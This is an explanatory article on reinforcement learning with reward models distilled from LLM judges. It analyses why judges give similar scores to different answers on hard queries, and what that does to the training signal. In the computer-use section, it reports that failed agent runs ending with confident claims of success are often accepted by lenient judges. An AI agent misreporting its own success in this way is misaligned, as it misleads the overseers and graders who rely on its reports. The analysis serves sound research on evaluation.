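# Reward models trained on LLM judges and their weak training signal on hard queries

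## How a judge's score becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own attempts. The model, called the policy, answers a query, a grader gives the answer a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make highly rewarded answers more likely. For some tasks, the grader can be a short program that compares a final number with the known solution or runs code against tests. No such program exists for an essay or a research report, so many developers now take the reward from another language model, either directly or through a reward model trained on its judgments.

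Training on a grader's scores only works if the grader can tell better answers from worse ones. Language models used as graders may often be unable to do this on difficult queries. A reward model trained on their scores would then have the same weakness, and the policy would learn little from those queries.

### From the judge to the policy

The process starts with a collection of queries and sample answers, usually written by an early version of the policy. An LLM judge, a language model prompted to evaluate answers, scores each answer or picks the better of two. Developers then train a separate model, the reward model, on these verdicts to predict how the judge would evaluate a given answer to a query. In the last step, which does not involve the judge, the policy answers many queries, the reward model scores each answer, and the training algorithm pushes the policy towards higher scores.

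The approach goes back to *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), which named it reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. Until then, human raters had supplied the labels for most reward models of this kind. Bai and colleagues had an assistant write pairs of responses to harmful prompts and asked a language model which was better under a written principle. They mixed these comparisons with human judgments of helpfulness, trained a preference model on the mixture, and used that model's scores as the reward.

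*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) compared AI labels with human ones. The researchers gave the judge, Google's PaLM 2 Large, a text and two candidate summaries, and took the probabilities it assigned to the tokens "1" and "2" as its preference, for instance 0.6 to 0.4. Because the order of the candidates could affect the result, they ran each pair in both orders and averaged. They then trained a much smaller model, PaLM 2 Extra-Small, to reproduce these preferences. They describe this as a form of distillation, in which a small model learns to copy the outputs of a larger one. Apart from pretraining, the judge's labels are such a reward model's only source of information about quality. On summarisation, human evaluators preferred the policy trained with this reward model to the supervised baseline 71% of the time, against 73% for a policy trained on human labels, a statistically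 insignificant difference. The method can therefore work well on average, but it is less clear whether it works on queries where the labels hardly differ.

The same arrangement now trains agents. The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese AI company StepFun, describes a 32-billion-parameter agent that searches the web and writes research reports. A strong model scored sample reports against rubrics (lists of specific criteria) and explained its scores. StepFun trained a cheaper model on those scores and explanations, and that model became the main source of reward while the agent practised. StepFun calls it a "Rubrics Judge", but it functions as a reward model.

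### Why developers train a reward model

The main reason is the time and computation a judge needs. *PAIR* (2026) estimates that a typical production-style run, with a reward for every step an agent takes, needs about 1,500 reward computations per training step and 0.77 million over 500 steps. A conventional reward model reads the answer once and outputs a number. A strong LLM judge writes out its reasoning first, and Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, consider the delay large enough to make using the judge directly during training intractable. Detailed rubrics add more computation, and StepFun expected dozens of model calls for each report.

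*Can Group Relative Policy Optimization Improve Thai Legal Reasoning and Question Answering?* (2025) compares training runs with two different graders. The run with a 72-billion-parameter judge took 264 GPU-hours and cost about $216, while the run with a light text-similarity measure took 104 GPU-hours and cost about $85. The text-similarity measure was not a distilled reward model, so the figures indicate how expensive a judge is, but only roughly how much distillation would save.

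The *RecGPT-V2 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a recommendation system, gives another reason besides expense for training a reward model on a judge's labels. The system's judge issued discrete labels, which the developers considered too coarse for fine adjustments to the policy, so they trained a reward model to turn them into continuous scores. This matters for hard queries because the approach relies on the reward model to supply gradations that the individual labels lack.

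Some developers still call the judge during training. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) spreads the judge calls, which take up most of the running time, over parallel workers. Lee and colleagues also tried using a prompted judge as the direct source of reward. In summarisation, human evaluators preferred the resulting policy 60% of the time over one trained through a reward model, when both methods used judges of the same size. Lee and colleagues suspect this is because the direct method skips the distillation and avoids staleness, the growing mismatch between the early answers a reward model learned from and the answers the policy gives later. In *A Unified Training Lifecycle for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Lyngkhoi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) present a software library that uses the LLM judge mainly for evaluation and offers a compact distilled scorer for training. Their reason is that calling the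 judge for every attempt improves the signal only slightly and adds a large delay.

### What the policy update responds to

Most of these systems train the policy with some version of the policy gradient, a rule for turning rewards into changes of the model's parameters. Xu and Ding (2025), in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, give its standard form:

$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}\big[(R(x,y)-b(x))\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

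Here *J* is the average reward that training tries to raise, *x* is a query, *y* is an answer drawn from the policy π, and *R* is the reward. The term ∇ log π(*y*|*x*) is the direction to move the parameters to make that answer more likely. The baseline *b*(*x*) is ideally the average reward the policy earns on that query. The difference *R* − *b* is the answer's advantage. Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

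A response group is a set of answers to one query that the grader scores together. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) gives an example of eight answers, six with a reward of 0.8, one with 0.6 and one with 0. Subtracting the average reward of 0.675 gives each of the six top answers an advantage of 0.125, the seventh −0.075 and the last −0.675. These advantages push the policy firmly away from the failed answer but don't indicate which of the six was best. Of the 28 possible pairs in the group, 15 are tied. If all eight rewards had been 0.8, the group would have been uniform and every advantage would have been zero.

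Adding 0.1 to every reward in the example would not change the advantages, because the average would rise by the same amount. Xu and colleagues show algebraically that if the baseline for an answer is the average reward of the other answers in its group, its advantage equals the average of its reward differences from those answers, so the general level of the rewards cancels out. If a judge gave 9 out of 10 to every answer on an easy query and 3 out of 10 to every answer on a difficult one, it would separate the two queries correctly, but the policy would learn nothing from either. The policy learns which answers to favour only from within-query differences, which are the differences in reward between answers to the same query.

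This also holds when the baseline is not computed from a group. Xu and Ding use a running estimate from earlier in training, so a single answer can have a non-zero advantage even when other answers to the same query would have earned the same reward. But if every answer the policy might give earns the same reward, these updates cancel on average and add only noise, because raising one answer's probability lowers that of others.

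The total reward can also vary even when a judge gives every response the same score. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) uses a reward that combines a score for a reasoning plan with whether a second model succeeds in carrying out the plan. If a judge supplies the score and gives every plan for a problem the same one, a short proof shows that the expected reward ranks the plans in order of their chance of success, so training continues without any contribution from the judge.

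Reward variance is the usual measure of how clearly a reward model separates answers. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, define it over the answers a policy is likely to give to one query. It equals half the average squared difference in reward between two of those answers drawn at random. They prove that low reward variance slows learning, however accurately the reward model ranks answers. Reward variance depends on both the reward model and the policy, so a reward model that separates one policy's likely answers well may barely separate another's.

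### Two meanings of a hard query

A query can be hard for the policy, meaning the policy usually fails it. With a pass-or-fail reward, the standard deviation of the reward is √(*p*(1−*p*)), where *p* is the policy's chance of success. The standard deviation is 0.5 when the policy succeeds half the time and 0.14 when it succeeds one time in fifty. Rewards on a hard query therefore vary little even if the grader makes no mistakes.

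A query can also be hard for the judge when the answers differ in ways it cannot reliably assess. Xu and colleagues report results on the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a grader notices subtle changes in content and is not swayed by style. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a leading reward model of its time, ranked 46.6% of pairs correctly, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. DeepSeek-R1, acting as a judge with time to reason, ranked 78.9% correctly. Low accuracy is a different fault from flat scores, because a grader that confidently prefers the wrong answer still produces a strong training signal, but in the wrong direction.

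How hard a query is for the policy to answer often differs from how hard the response is for a judge to grade. A policy may fail a competition problem on every attempt, even though a grader with the known solution can check each answer instantly. A policy may also write fluent market analyses easily, while a judge without access to the underlying figures may be unable to tell which one is sound. Results from mathematics with checkable answers are therefore weak evidence of how judges grade research reports.

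### Equal answers and missed differences

Equal scores may be correct, or the judge may have missed a real difference between the responses. When Lee and colleagues evaluated harmlessness, they found many responses equally safe, so they had people rate each response separately instead of ranking them. A judge would have been correct to give those equally safe responses the same score.

Whether answers differ in quality depends on the standard used to judge them. Suppose eight attempts at a proof all fail. They are equal if only a finished proof counts, yet one may have found the key step and made an error only in the last line. Developers sometimes choose the coarser standard deliberately. StepFun first had its graders mark each criterion as fully, partially or not satisfied, worth 1, 0.5 and 0. Strong models agreed less with one another, and with human experts, about the "partially satisfied"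 cases, so for desirable features StepFun merged that category with "not satisfied". This made the reward more consistent, but it no longer distinguished partly met requirements from unmet ones for those features.

Equal rewards give zero advantage, so the policy update is the same whether the answers are equal in quality or the grader missed a difference between them. The remedies differ, however. If the answers are equal in quality, a more discerning grader won't help, and the policy has to produce more varied answers or practise on other queries. Developers can't identify the cause from the scores alone. They need an independent measure of quality, such as a verified solution or a careful human ranking.

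Scores can bunch at either end of the scale or in the middle:

- **At the bottom**, typically because the policy fails every time and the grader gives no partial credit.
- **At the top**, either because every answer succeeds or because the judge is lenient. *GRRM* (2026), on machine translation, describes judges that score one translation at a time and frequently award the maximum, which shrinks the differences within a group. A query can thus be hard for the judge without looking hard at all, since every answer to it gets full marks.
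- **In the middle**, when the judge is unsure. The procedures in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* show how this could arise. For direct scoring, Lee and colleagues averaged the marks from 1 to 10, weighted by the probability the judge gave to each. A judge that spread its probability evenly would return 5.5 for every answer. Likewise, a judge that always chose whichever answer came first would, after averaging over both orders, produce a label of 0.5 to 0.5.

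The uniform 5.5 is hypothetical and follows from the arithmetic, but Lee and colleagues did find judges favouring an answer because of its place in the order, and smaller judges were especially prone to this. Where identical scores fall on the scale only hints at their cause, since answers that all score zero may still differ in quality, and answers that all score ten may deserve it.

### The claim as a chain

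The worry about judge-trained reward models combines four claims. Each can fail while the others hold.

1. **On hard queries, the judge gives nearly the same score to answers that differ in quality.** Testing this requires answers whose relative merit is known from some other source. Ties between equally bad answers do not count in its favour.

2. **A reward model fitted to those scores separates the answers no better.** This could be false. A reward model also sees queries on which the judge's labels do differ, and it might carry over what it learned there.

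3. **Small differences in reward give the policy a weak or unreliable update.** How weak depends on the training algorithm. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common one, divides each advantage by the spread of rewards in the group, which can magnify very small differences.

4. **The trained policy ends up worse on those queries than it would have with a more discerning grader.** The cleanest test compares two training runs that differ only in the grader and measures the results independently. Skills learned on other queries might make up the loss.

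Few experiments examine more than one or two of these links. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, for example, records both the ties in a judge's rewards and the performance of policies trained on those rewards. However, it does not test the second link, because the rewards come directly from a prompted judge.

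## Why LLM judges give similar scores to different answers on hard queries

An LLM judge can give two answers of different quality the same score for several reasons. Its scale may have too few values to express the difference. It may be lenient and give full marks to anything plausible, or so cautious that it rarely uses the top and bottom of the scale. It may also be unable to work out which answer is right, and so score the answers on how they read.

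Short scales, leniency and caution can bunch scores together on easy queries as well as hard ones. The evidence is mixed on whether difficulty makes the bunching worse.

### Scales with too few values

Many judges return a whole number from 1 to 5, or just pass or fail. In a group of eight answers, a pass-or-fail judge has to tie at least 12 of the 28 pairs, and it ties more unless it splits the group down the middle. A five-point scale forces at least 3 ties, and a ten-point scale forces none. Real judges usually tie more pairs than this because they use some scores much more than others. If a judge gives score *k* to a share *p<sub>k</sub>* of answers, two answers drawn at random tie with probability

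$$P(\text{tie})=\sum_k p_k^2$$

If a judge uses five scores equally often, two answers picked at random have a 20% chance of getting the same score. The chance rises to 39% if the judge gives 4 to half of all answers, 5 to a third and 3 to the rest. Answers with the same score can still differ in quality. For example, a judge that would have given two answers 3.6 and 4.4 on a finer scale gives both of them a 4.

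One-point differences on a short scale are also less reliable than they look. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) had five models score answers from 1 to 5, then changed details of the prompt that should not affect the scores. Listing the descriptions of the five scores from highest to lowest, instead of lowest to highest, changed 24% of GPT-4o's scores on BiGGen Bench, a collection of varied writing and reasoning tasks. It changed 46% of the scores from Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. Most of the changes were by one point. Because only some scores changed, the reordering could create or break a tie between two answers.

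An experiment on mathematics gives some idea of how much accuracy a judge loses by scoring on a coarse scale. Shen, Tu and Wang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge*, collected one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem from the same small "student" model. They counted a judgment as right only if the correct solution got a higher reward, so a tie was a mistake. On competition problems, the judge Qwen3.5-9B ranked 71.8% of pairs correctly when it rated solutions from 1 to 10 against a fixed rubric. It ranked 94.9% correctly when it answered only "Yes" or "No" to whether the solution was correct and the reward was calculated from the probabilities of those two words.

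The two methods used different prompts as well as different scales, and Shen and colleagues do not report how many of the failures were ties. With Qwen3-8B as the judge, the two methods had almost the same results, 89.7% and 91.0%. So a coarse scale may hurt one judge's results a lot and barely affect another's.

A continuous score does not guarantee a spread either. The yes-or-no reward is

$$s=\sigma(u)\cdot\mathbb{I}\{\sigma(u)\ge a\},\qquad u=\frac{\log p(\text{Yes})-\log p(\text{No})}{\tau}$$

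where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, τ is a temperature that controls how sharply it does so, and *a* is a threshold below which the reward becomes 0. With τ at 1, a judge that puts the odds of "Yes" at 99 to 1 for one solution and 999 to 1 for another gives them 0.990 and 0.999. The odds differ tenfold but the rewards by less than 0.01. At the other end, the threshold turns all the weakest solutions into exact ties at zero. A judge that is confident about every answer therefore produces bunched scores even on a scale with unlimited values.

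### Lenient judges

A lenient judge gives mostly high scores and few low ones. Li and colleagues compared their judges' scores with those of human raters on BiGGen Bench and FLASK, two sets of instructions and answers. DeepSeek-V3 gave the maximum score of 5 to more than half of the answers. GPT-4o tended to give 4, and Mistral-Small gave 4 more often than the human raters did. Changing the order or labels of the scores affected individual results but mostly left each judge's overall distribution unchanged, except for Qwen3-8B's.

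These distributions pool answers to many instructions, so they do not show how much scores differ among answers to the same instruction, which is the signal used in training. DeepSeek-V3 could have given a 5 to every answer on half of the instructions, or to the better half of the answers on every instruction, and the share of 5s would be the same. BiGGen Bench has four answers to each of 695 instructions, so the data would allow a breakdown by instruction, but Li and colleagues do not report one.

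A prompt can change where a judge's scores cluster if it includes an example score. When Li and colleagues added a reference answer labelled with a score between 1 and 4, DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen3 models they tested tended to give other answers a similar score.

The most detailed evidence on leniency comes from agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,019 runs by such agents on websites, phones and desktop computers. Three people labelled each run as a success or a failure, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. Sun and colleagues then tested 27 models as judges. Each judge read the agent's account of every step, looked at the last five screenshots and decided whether the agent had completed the task.

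Across all judges, failed runs were wrongly accepted three times as often as successful ones were wrongly rejected. Among the strongest judges, the ratio was about two to one. Every judge's most frequent mistake was accepting a task the agent had left incomplete, which made up two thirds of all errors. When the verdict is pass or fail, this leniency gives the accepted failures the same score as successful runs.

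Judges seem to give different answers similar scores because they rely on what the agent wrote. Using the last three screenshots instead of the last five changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point, but removing the agent's text lowered it by 7.2 points on average and changed 22.7% of verdicts. A failed run that ends with a confident claim of success can therefore get the same verdict as a real success, even though the failure may be visible on the screen. The judges also tend to make mistakes on the same runs. A majority vote of the top three was only about a point more accurate than the best judge alone.

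Leniency also hides differences among answers that are all acceptable. Annotators rated how well the agent's actions matched the purpose of the task in the 440 successful runs, and nearly all judges had trouble reproducing those ratings. Sun and colleagues report that judges gave the top rating almost regardless of the run. The best judge, GPT-5.5, averaged 58.7% accuracy across the two rating levels the annotators used, while always giving the top rating would average 50%. Judges did better at spotting wasted steps, which are easier to see in the record.

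*LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (Son, Ko and colleagues, 2024) compared model scores with human scores for Korean answers on a five-point scale. Smaller models did not mark down poor answers enough, while GPT-4o and the Llama 3.1 models gave few high marks. Strict judges can also give similar scores to different answers, but those scores are lower than a lenient judge's.

### Judges that avoid the ends of the scale

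Human raters often avoid the highest and lowest scores, which psychologists call central tendency. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do the same with the Clock Drawing Test, which doctors use to screen for cognitive impairment. The patient draws a clock showing ten past eleven, and a clinician scores the drawing from 0 (unrecognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). Zhang and colleagues gave several models this scale and 597 drawings, with about the same number at each score.

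Clinicians gave 97 drawings a score of 0, and GPT-5 gave 57 of those a 1. Clinicians gave another 100 drawings a 5, and GPT-5 gave 60 of those a 4. The other models' scores also tended towards the middle of the scale. Although this pattern is called central tendency, GPT-5's scores clustered at 1 and 4, one point from each end, rather than in the middle. Its errors in the middle of the scale were smaller and more balanced.

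Some of this would appear in any rater that makes mistakes, because a rater can only err upward on a 0 and downward on a 5. Zhang and colleagues reply that an image model they had trained on the clinicians' scores also made errors, but without a consistent direction. They add that GPT-5 did use the top score, but often for the wrong drawings. It gave a 5 to 26 of the drawings whose true score was 4 and to only 22 of those whose true score was 5, so it could not tell good drawings from excellent ones.

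At the low end of the scale, GPT-5 partly distinguished answers whose true score was 0 from those whose true score was 1. It gave a 0 to about a third of the true 0s and to only two of the true 1s. Scoring both groups one point higher would have done no harm, because training responds only to differences between scores. The signal disappears only when answers of different quality get the same score, as most of the true 0s and true 1s did here.

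Changing the prompt helped only partly. Adding thirty scored examples to the prompt raised the share of true 5s that GPT-5 scored correctly from 22% to 52%, but the share of true 0s only from 35% to 41%. To test whether medical language was making the model cautious, Zhang and colleagues removed it, and the share of true 5s scored correctly fell to 5%. They suggest that models may have learned this scoring pattern from the human ratings used to train them, though they do not test this.

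It is unclear how far the result applies to text. Zhang and colleagues cite a study by Li and colleagues as earlier evidence that models avoid extreme scores, but DeepSeek-V3's tendency to give 5s is evidence against this. Scoring habits seem to vary between judges and may also depend on the task. Zhang and colleagues also do not separate easy-to-score drawings from difficult ones, so their audit shows that models avoid extreme scores but not whether this is related to hard queries.

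### Judges that cannot tell which answer is right

A judge that cannot work out the correct answer has to rely on surface features, such as clear structure, a confident tone and familiar-looking steps. If the answers all look equally polished, as several attempts by the same policy often do, the scores will cluster. If the answers differ in style, the scores may vary widely with style, regardless of quality. The problem therefore has no typical score distribution and can be present even when the scores are widely spread.

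If judges struggle because they can't solve the problem, showing them a solution should help. The mathematics experiment by Shen and colleagues comes close to testing this. In one method, the judge rated solutions from 1 to 10 against a rubric without seeing the answer. In another, it used a similar scale but was given a correct reference solution. With the reference, results on competition problems improved from 61.5% to 96.2% of pairs for Gemma3-12B, from 71.8% to 95.0% for Qwen3.5-9B and from 89.7% to 97.4% for Qwen3-8B. The gains were large for two of the three judges, but the instructions also differed between methods, so the reference solution may not explain all of the improvement.

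However, a judge need not be able to produce an answer to recognise it. Shen and colleagues also had Qwen3-8B, their judge for grade-school problems, answer a large set of such problems without writing out any reasoning. Its answers matched the supplied ones only 49% of the time. When the same model read a student's solution and answered "Yes" or "No", again without reasoning first, it ranked the correct solution above the incorrect one in 88% of pairs. The two figures are not exactly comparable, because they come from different sets of problems and some of the supplied answers were wrong, but they suggest that checking someone else's steps can be much easier than finding them.

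It is hard to say how far this holds for problems the judge cannot solve, because Shen and colleagues do not separate those problems in their results. The cleanest test would first record which problems a judge can solve given time to reason, then compare its scores on those with its scores on the rest.

### Whether difficulty makes the bunching worse

If difficulty alone made judges worse, they should do worse on competition mathematics than on grade-school mathematics. Shen and colleagues tested two judges on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, and AIME, an American competition for strong secondary-school students. The table gives the share of pairs in which the correct solution got the higher reward.

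| Judge | Source of the reward | GSM8K | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Probability of "Yes" | 88.0% | 91.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Likelihood of the solution's text | 81.5% | 93.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Rating against a rubric | 74.5% | 89.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Rating with a reference solution | 86.5% | 97.4% |
| Gemma3-12B | Probability of "Yes" | 85.0% | 84.6% |
| Gemma3-12B | Likelihood of the solution's text | 49.5% | 37.2% |
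| Gemma3-12B | Rating against a rubric | 70.0% | 61.5% |
| Gemma3-12B | Rating with a reference solution | 79.5% | 96.2% |

Qwen3-8B did better on the competition problems with all four methods. Gemma3-12B did worse on them with three of the methods, although by less than half a point with one. With 78 competition problems, gaps of three or four points could easily be chance, but several gaps are much larger.

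The comparison does not isolate the effect of difficulty, because different student models wrote the two sets of solutions. On GSM8K, a model with 125 million parameters wrote short Python programs, which the judge had to check by reading. On AIME, a larger model wrote long chains of reasoning in words, which may give a judge more information to use in scoring.

The choice of problems matters even more. Shen and colleagues kept only AIME problems for which the student had produced at least two correct solutions and one incorrect one. Before training, the student solved only about one in eight recent AIME problems, so AIME as a whole was hard for it. But the student, with 0.6 billion parameters, could sometimes solve the problems that remained, and they may have been fairly easy for a judge more than ten times its size.

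The table also has an example of low accuracy without bunching. Gemma3-12B's likelihood score is the average probability it gives to the words of a solution, and two solutions almost never get exactly the same score. An accuracy of 37.2% therefore means that the wrong solution usually scored higher.

#### Hard cases for judges of computer-use agents

The OSReward benchmark includes a more direct test, a subset of 284 runs that are hard to judge. Sun and colleagues drew most of them from runs on which their annotators had disagreed, and checked the labels again. All 27 judges were 20 to 43 percentage points less accurate on this subset than on the full set. The most accurate judge, Claude Opus 4.8, fell from 89.7% to 69.7%, and the average judge reached 52%. About 70% of the hard runs are failures, so a judge that always answered "fail" would have matched the best model.

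The size of these drops partly reflects how Sun and colleagues chose the runs. They deliberately raised the share of failures, and many of the failures read like completed tasks, which lenient judges get wrong. Balanced accuracy, which averages a judge's accuracy on successes with its accuracy on failures, corrects for the share of failures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 21 points in balanced accuracy and 29 in ordinary accuracy. Balanced accuracy does not correct for the choice of deceptive cases, so the same judge would probably lose less on an ordinary sample of difficult runs.

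Accuracy also does not reveal how often a judge gives different runs the same verdict, but a short calculation does. Let *s* be the share of successful runs that a judge accepts and *f* the share of failed runs that it rejects. For one successful run and one failed run drawn at random:

$$P(\text{right order})=sf,\quad P(\text{tie})=s(1-f)+(1-s)f,\quad P(\text{wrong order})=(1-s)(1-f)$$

Applied to the shares that Sun and colleagues report, this gives:

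| Judge | Tied, full set | Tied, hard set | Right order, hard set | Wrong order, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18% | 42% | 49% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21% | 54% | 41% | 5% |
| GPT-5 | 22% | 52% | 28% | 20% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 54% | 97% | 1% | 1% |

Ties became much more common on the hard runs for all four judges. Qwen3-VL-30B, a small open model, gave almost every hard run the same verdict, accepting 98.8% of the successes and 98.5% of the failures. A reward model trained on these verdicts would learn little except to predict that runs succeed.

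GPT-5 failed in a different way. Its balanced accuracy on the hard set was 53.8%, not far above Qwen3-VL-30B's 50.2% or the 50% expected from random guessing, but it gave both verdicts often. It rejected 57% of the successes and accepted 35% of the failures. Random verdicts would rank a quarter of the pairs correctly, rank a quarter in the wrong order, and tie the rest, and GPT-5 came fairly close to that. A policy trained on its verdicts would still receive updates, but many of them would be wrong.

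This is the best evidence here that judges give tied scores more often on hard queries, but it isn't a direct measurement. The calculation pairs runs from different tasks, whereas training compares attempts at the same task. Two attempts at one task may be more alike than two random runs, which would make ties even more common. The verdicts are also pass or fail, and a judge with a finer scale might have given some of the tied runs different scores. The hard set contains the kind of failure that judges tend to wrongly accept, so the figures for lenient judges are probably too high.

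#### Earlier comparisons of hard and easy questions

Two studies from 2024 also compared judges across levels of difficulty, using models that are now outdated. Son and colleagues paired correct and incorrect answers to easier questions, from school and college exams, and to harder ones, from a set of graduate-level science questions called GPQA. They concluded that the best judges of the time struggled with the harder questions. However, a much stronger model wrote the answers to the harder questions, so the quality of the writing changed along with the difficulty.

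In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) had LLM judges choose between correct and incorrect answers that the same model had given to the same question. Claude 3.5 picked the correct answer in 86% of pairs on a standard set of mathematics problems but in only 63% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. GPT-4o-mini did so in 81% and 57%, where guessing would give 50%. Basic questions can also be hard to judge. On a set of fairly basic Python problems, both judges picked the correct answer in only 54% of pairs. A program can look right and still fail a test, and the judges could not run the code.

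Frick and colleagues also report each judge's separability. They used each judge to rank 20 language models from thousands of comparisons, and separability seems to be the share of model pairs that the ranking separates with statistical confidence, not how far apart the judge's scores are. The reported values fit this reading, since they are all multiples of 1/190 and 20 models make 190 pairs. A slight preference for one model adds up over many queries, so a judge could have high separability while tying the answers to most individual queries, and separability is therefore not evidence about reward variance.

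#### What a direct measurement would need

None of these studies directly measures how the spread of a judge's scores among answers to one query changes with the query's difficulty. Most report how often a judge is right, and those that show full score distributions do not separate them by difficulty. The tie rates for computer-use agents come closest, but they depend on a set of deliberately deceptive runs.

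A better test could use existing data from Frick and colleagues, who published 32 answers to each of 2,555 questions, with every answer checked for correctness. Researchers could have a judge score all 32 answers, compute the standard deviation of the scores for each question, and compare it with how often the policy was right. If a question had many correct and many incorrect answers but the judge's scores varied little, that would mean the judge had failed to distinguish between them.

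Even this would leave out some of the most important queries. Frick and colleagues discarded questions that a model always got right or always got wrong, and for most benchmarks also those with fewer than 10% or more than 90% correct answers. Shen and colleagues required at least one correct solution to every problem. Both choices make sense for comparing right answers with wrong ones, but they remove the queries on which a policy fails every time. On those queries, a useful judge would have to distinguish answers that are nearly right from those that are far off, and we can't test whether it does with labels that only mark answers as correct or incorrect.

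## What a reward model learns from a judge's nearly constant scores

A reward model learns from many judgments, so if a judge scores better answers slightly higher on average, the model can learn that tendency even when most individual pairs tie. It can't learn to prefer better answers from the judge's scores if the average is the same for good and bad answers. How much of a weak tendency the model learns depends on how developers fit it and handle ties.

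### Fitting the judge's scores

The simplest method is to have the reward model predict the judge's score and to penalise the square of its error. Let *s* be the judge's score for answer *y* to query *x*, and let *r* be the reward model's prediction. The average penalty has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[(r-s)^2]=\big(r-\mathbb{E}[s\mid x,y]\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}(s\mid x,y)$$

The variance term measures how much the score would change if the judge graded the same answer again, and no prediction can reduce it. The other term falls to zero when *r* equals the judge's average score for that answer. The training data rarely contains the same answer twice, so in practice the reward model learns the average score across answers it represents similarly.

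Suppose a judge gives 5 out of 5 to 70% of sound answers and 60% of flawed ones, and gives 4 to the rest. A sound and a flawed answer then tie 54% of the time, but their average scores are 4.7 and 4.6. With enough examples, the reward model learns the gap of 0.1. RecGPT-V2 relied on this effect to train a reward model that turns coarse labels into continuous scores. If the judge gave 5 to 95% of both kinds, the reward model would learn no gap however many examples it saw.

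Small gaps also take a lot of data to detect. In the example, it takes about 180 labelled answers of each kind for the gap of 0.1 to be twice its standard error. A gap of 0.01 would need about a hundred times as many.

Some judges often give different answers the same score, even after averaging. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 each rate every answer ten times from 0 to 4, then averaged each judge's ratings. Among pairs of answers to the same query, 27% still tied with one judge and 36% with the other. Some of the tied answers may be equally good, but where they aren't, ten ratings per answer did not reveal the difference.

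Other judges separate answers, but only slightly. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges on pairs of answers in which GPT-4 had preferred one. The preferred answers nearly always scored high, often above 8 out of 10, and the rejected ones scored only slightly lower. On a five-point scale, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave the preferred answer a strictly higher score in 50.1% of pairs, and InternLM2.5 20B did so in only 16.9%. A reward model trained on such scores would mostly learn to give answers high scores.

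### Fitting the judge's preferences

Many developers instead train the reward model on comparisons, usually with the Bradley–Terry model, which predicts how often the judge will prefer one answer to another from the difference between their rewards. If Δ is the reward of answer *a* minus the reward of answer *b*, the predicted chance that the judge prefers *a* is σ(Δ), where σ is the logistic function.

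If the judge in fact prefers *a* a share *p* of the time, the average loss and its slope are

$$L(\Delta)=-p\log\sigma(\Delta)-(1-p)\log\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big),\qquad L'(\Delta)=\sigma(\Delta)-p$$

The loss is lowest where the slope is zero, which means σ(Δ) = *p*, or

$$\Delta=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If the policy is equally likely to give either answer, the reward variance is Δ²/4. The table shows how fast it shrinks as the judge becomes less consistent.

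| How often the judge prefers the better answer | Reward gap | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4.60 | 5.28 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.21 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |

When *p* falls from 0.9 to 0.55, the reward gap becomes 11 times smaller and the reward variance about 120 times smaller. The reward model still ranks the two answers correctly, but Razin and colleagues proved that low reward variance slows the policy's training.

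The gap measures how consistently the judge prefers an answer, not how much better the answer is. If a judge always prefers answers with headings, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so the gap keeps growing until training ends or some limit on the model stops it. If the judge guesses between an excellent answer and a poor one, the reward model learns to score them alike. The formula also covers soft labels like those of Lee and colleagues. If a judge assigns probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 to every such pair, the reward model learns a gap of 0.41.

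#### What developers do with ties

When a judge scores answers one at a time, developers who want comparisons can count a tied pair as half a win for each answer, or drop it.

Suppose a judge ties two thirds of pairs and ranks the better answer higher in two thirds of the others. If each tie counts as half a win for each answer, *p* is 5/9 and the reward model learns a gap of 0.22. If developers drop the ties, *p* is 2/3, the gap is 0.69, and the reward variance is roughly ten times as large. Dropping the ties doesn't make the direction of the preference more reliable, and it leaves the reward model with only a third as many training examples.

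The choice between counting ties and dropping them matters most for queries on which the judge ties almost every answer. Counting the ties teaches the reward model to give those answers equal rewards, whereas dropping them teaches it nothing about those answers, so it scores them using what it learned from other queries. Squared-error training has the same effect as counting the ties, because it penalises the reward model for giving different rewards to answers that the judge scored alike.

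### When a bounded output squeezes the scores

A reward model can produce bunched scores even when its labels were perfectly informative. Some reward models pass their raw output through a sigmoid (logistic) function to keep the reward between 0 and 1. Raw outputs of 0 and 1 become rewards of 0.50 and 0.73, while raw outputs of 5 and 6 become 0.993 and 0.998. The second gap is about 55 times smaller, which makes the reward variance about 3,000 times smaller.

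Here the reward model has learned the difference, but the last step of the calculation has shrunk it. Developers can check this by looking at the raw outputs from before that step. If those are well separated, using them as the reward restores the gap. If they are also close together, the cause is in the labels or in what the model learned from them.

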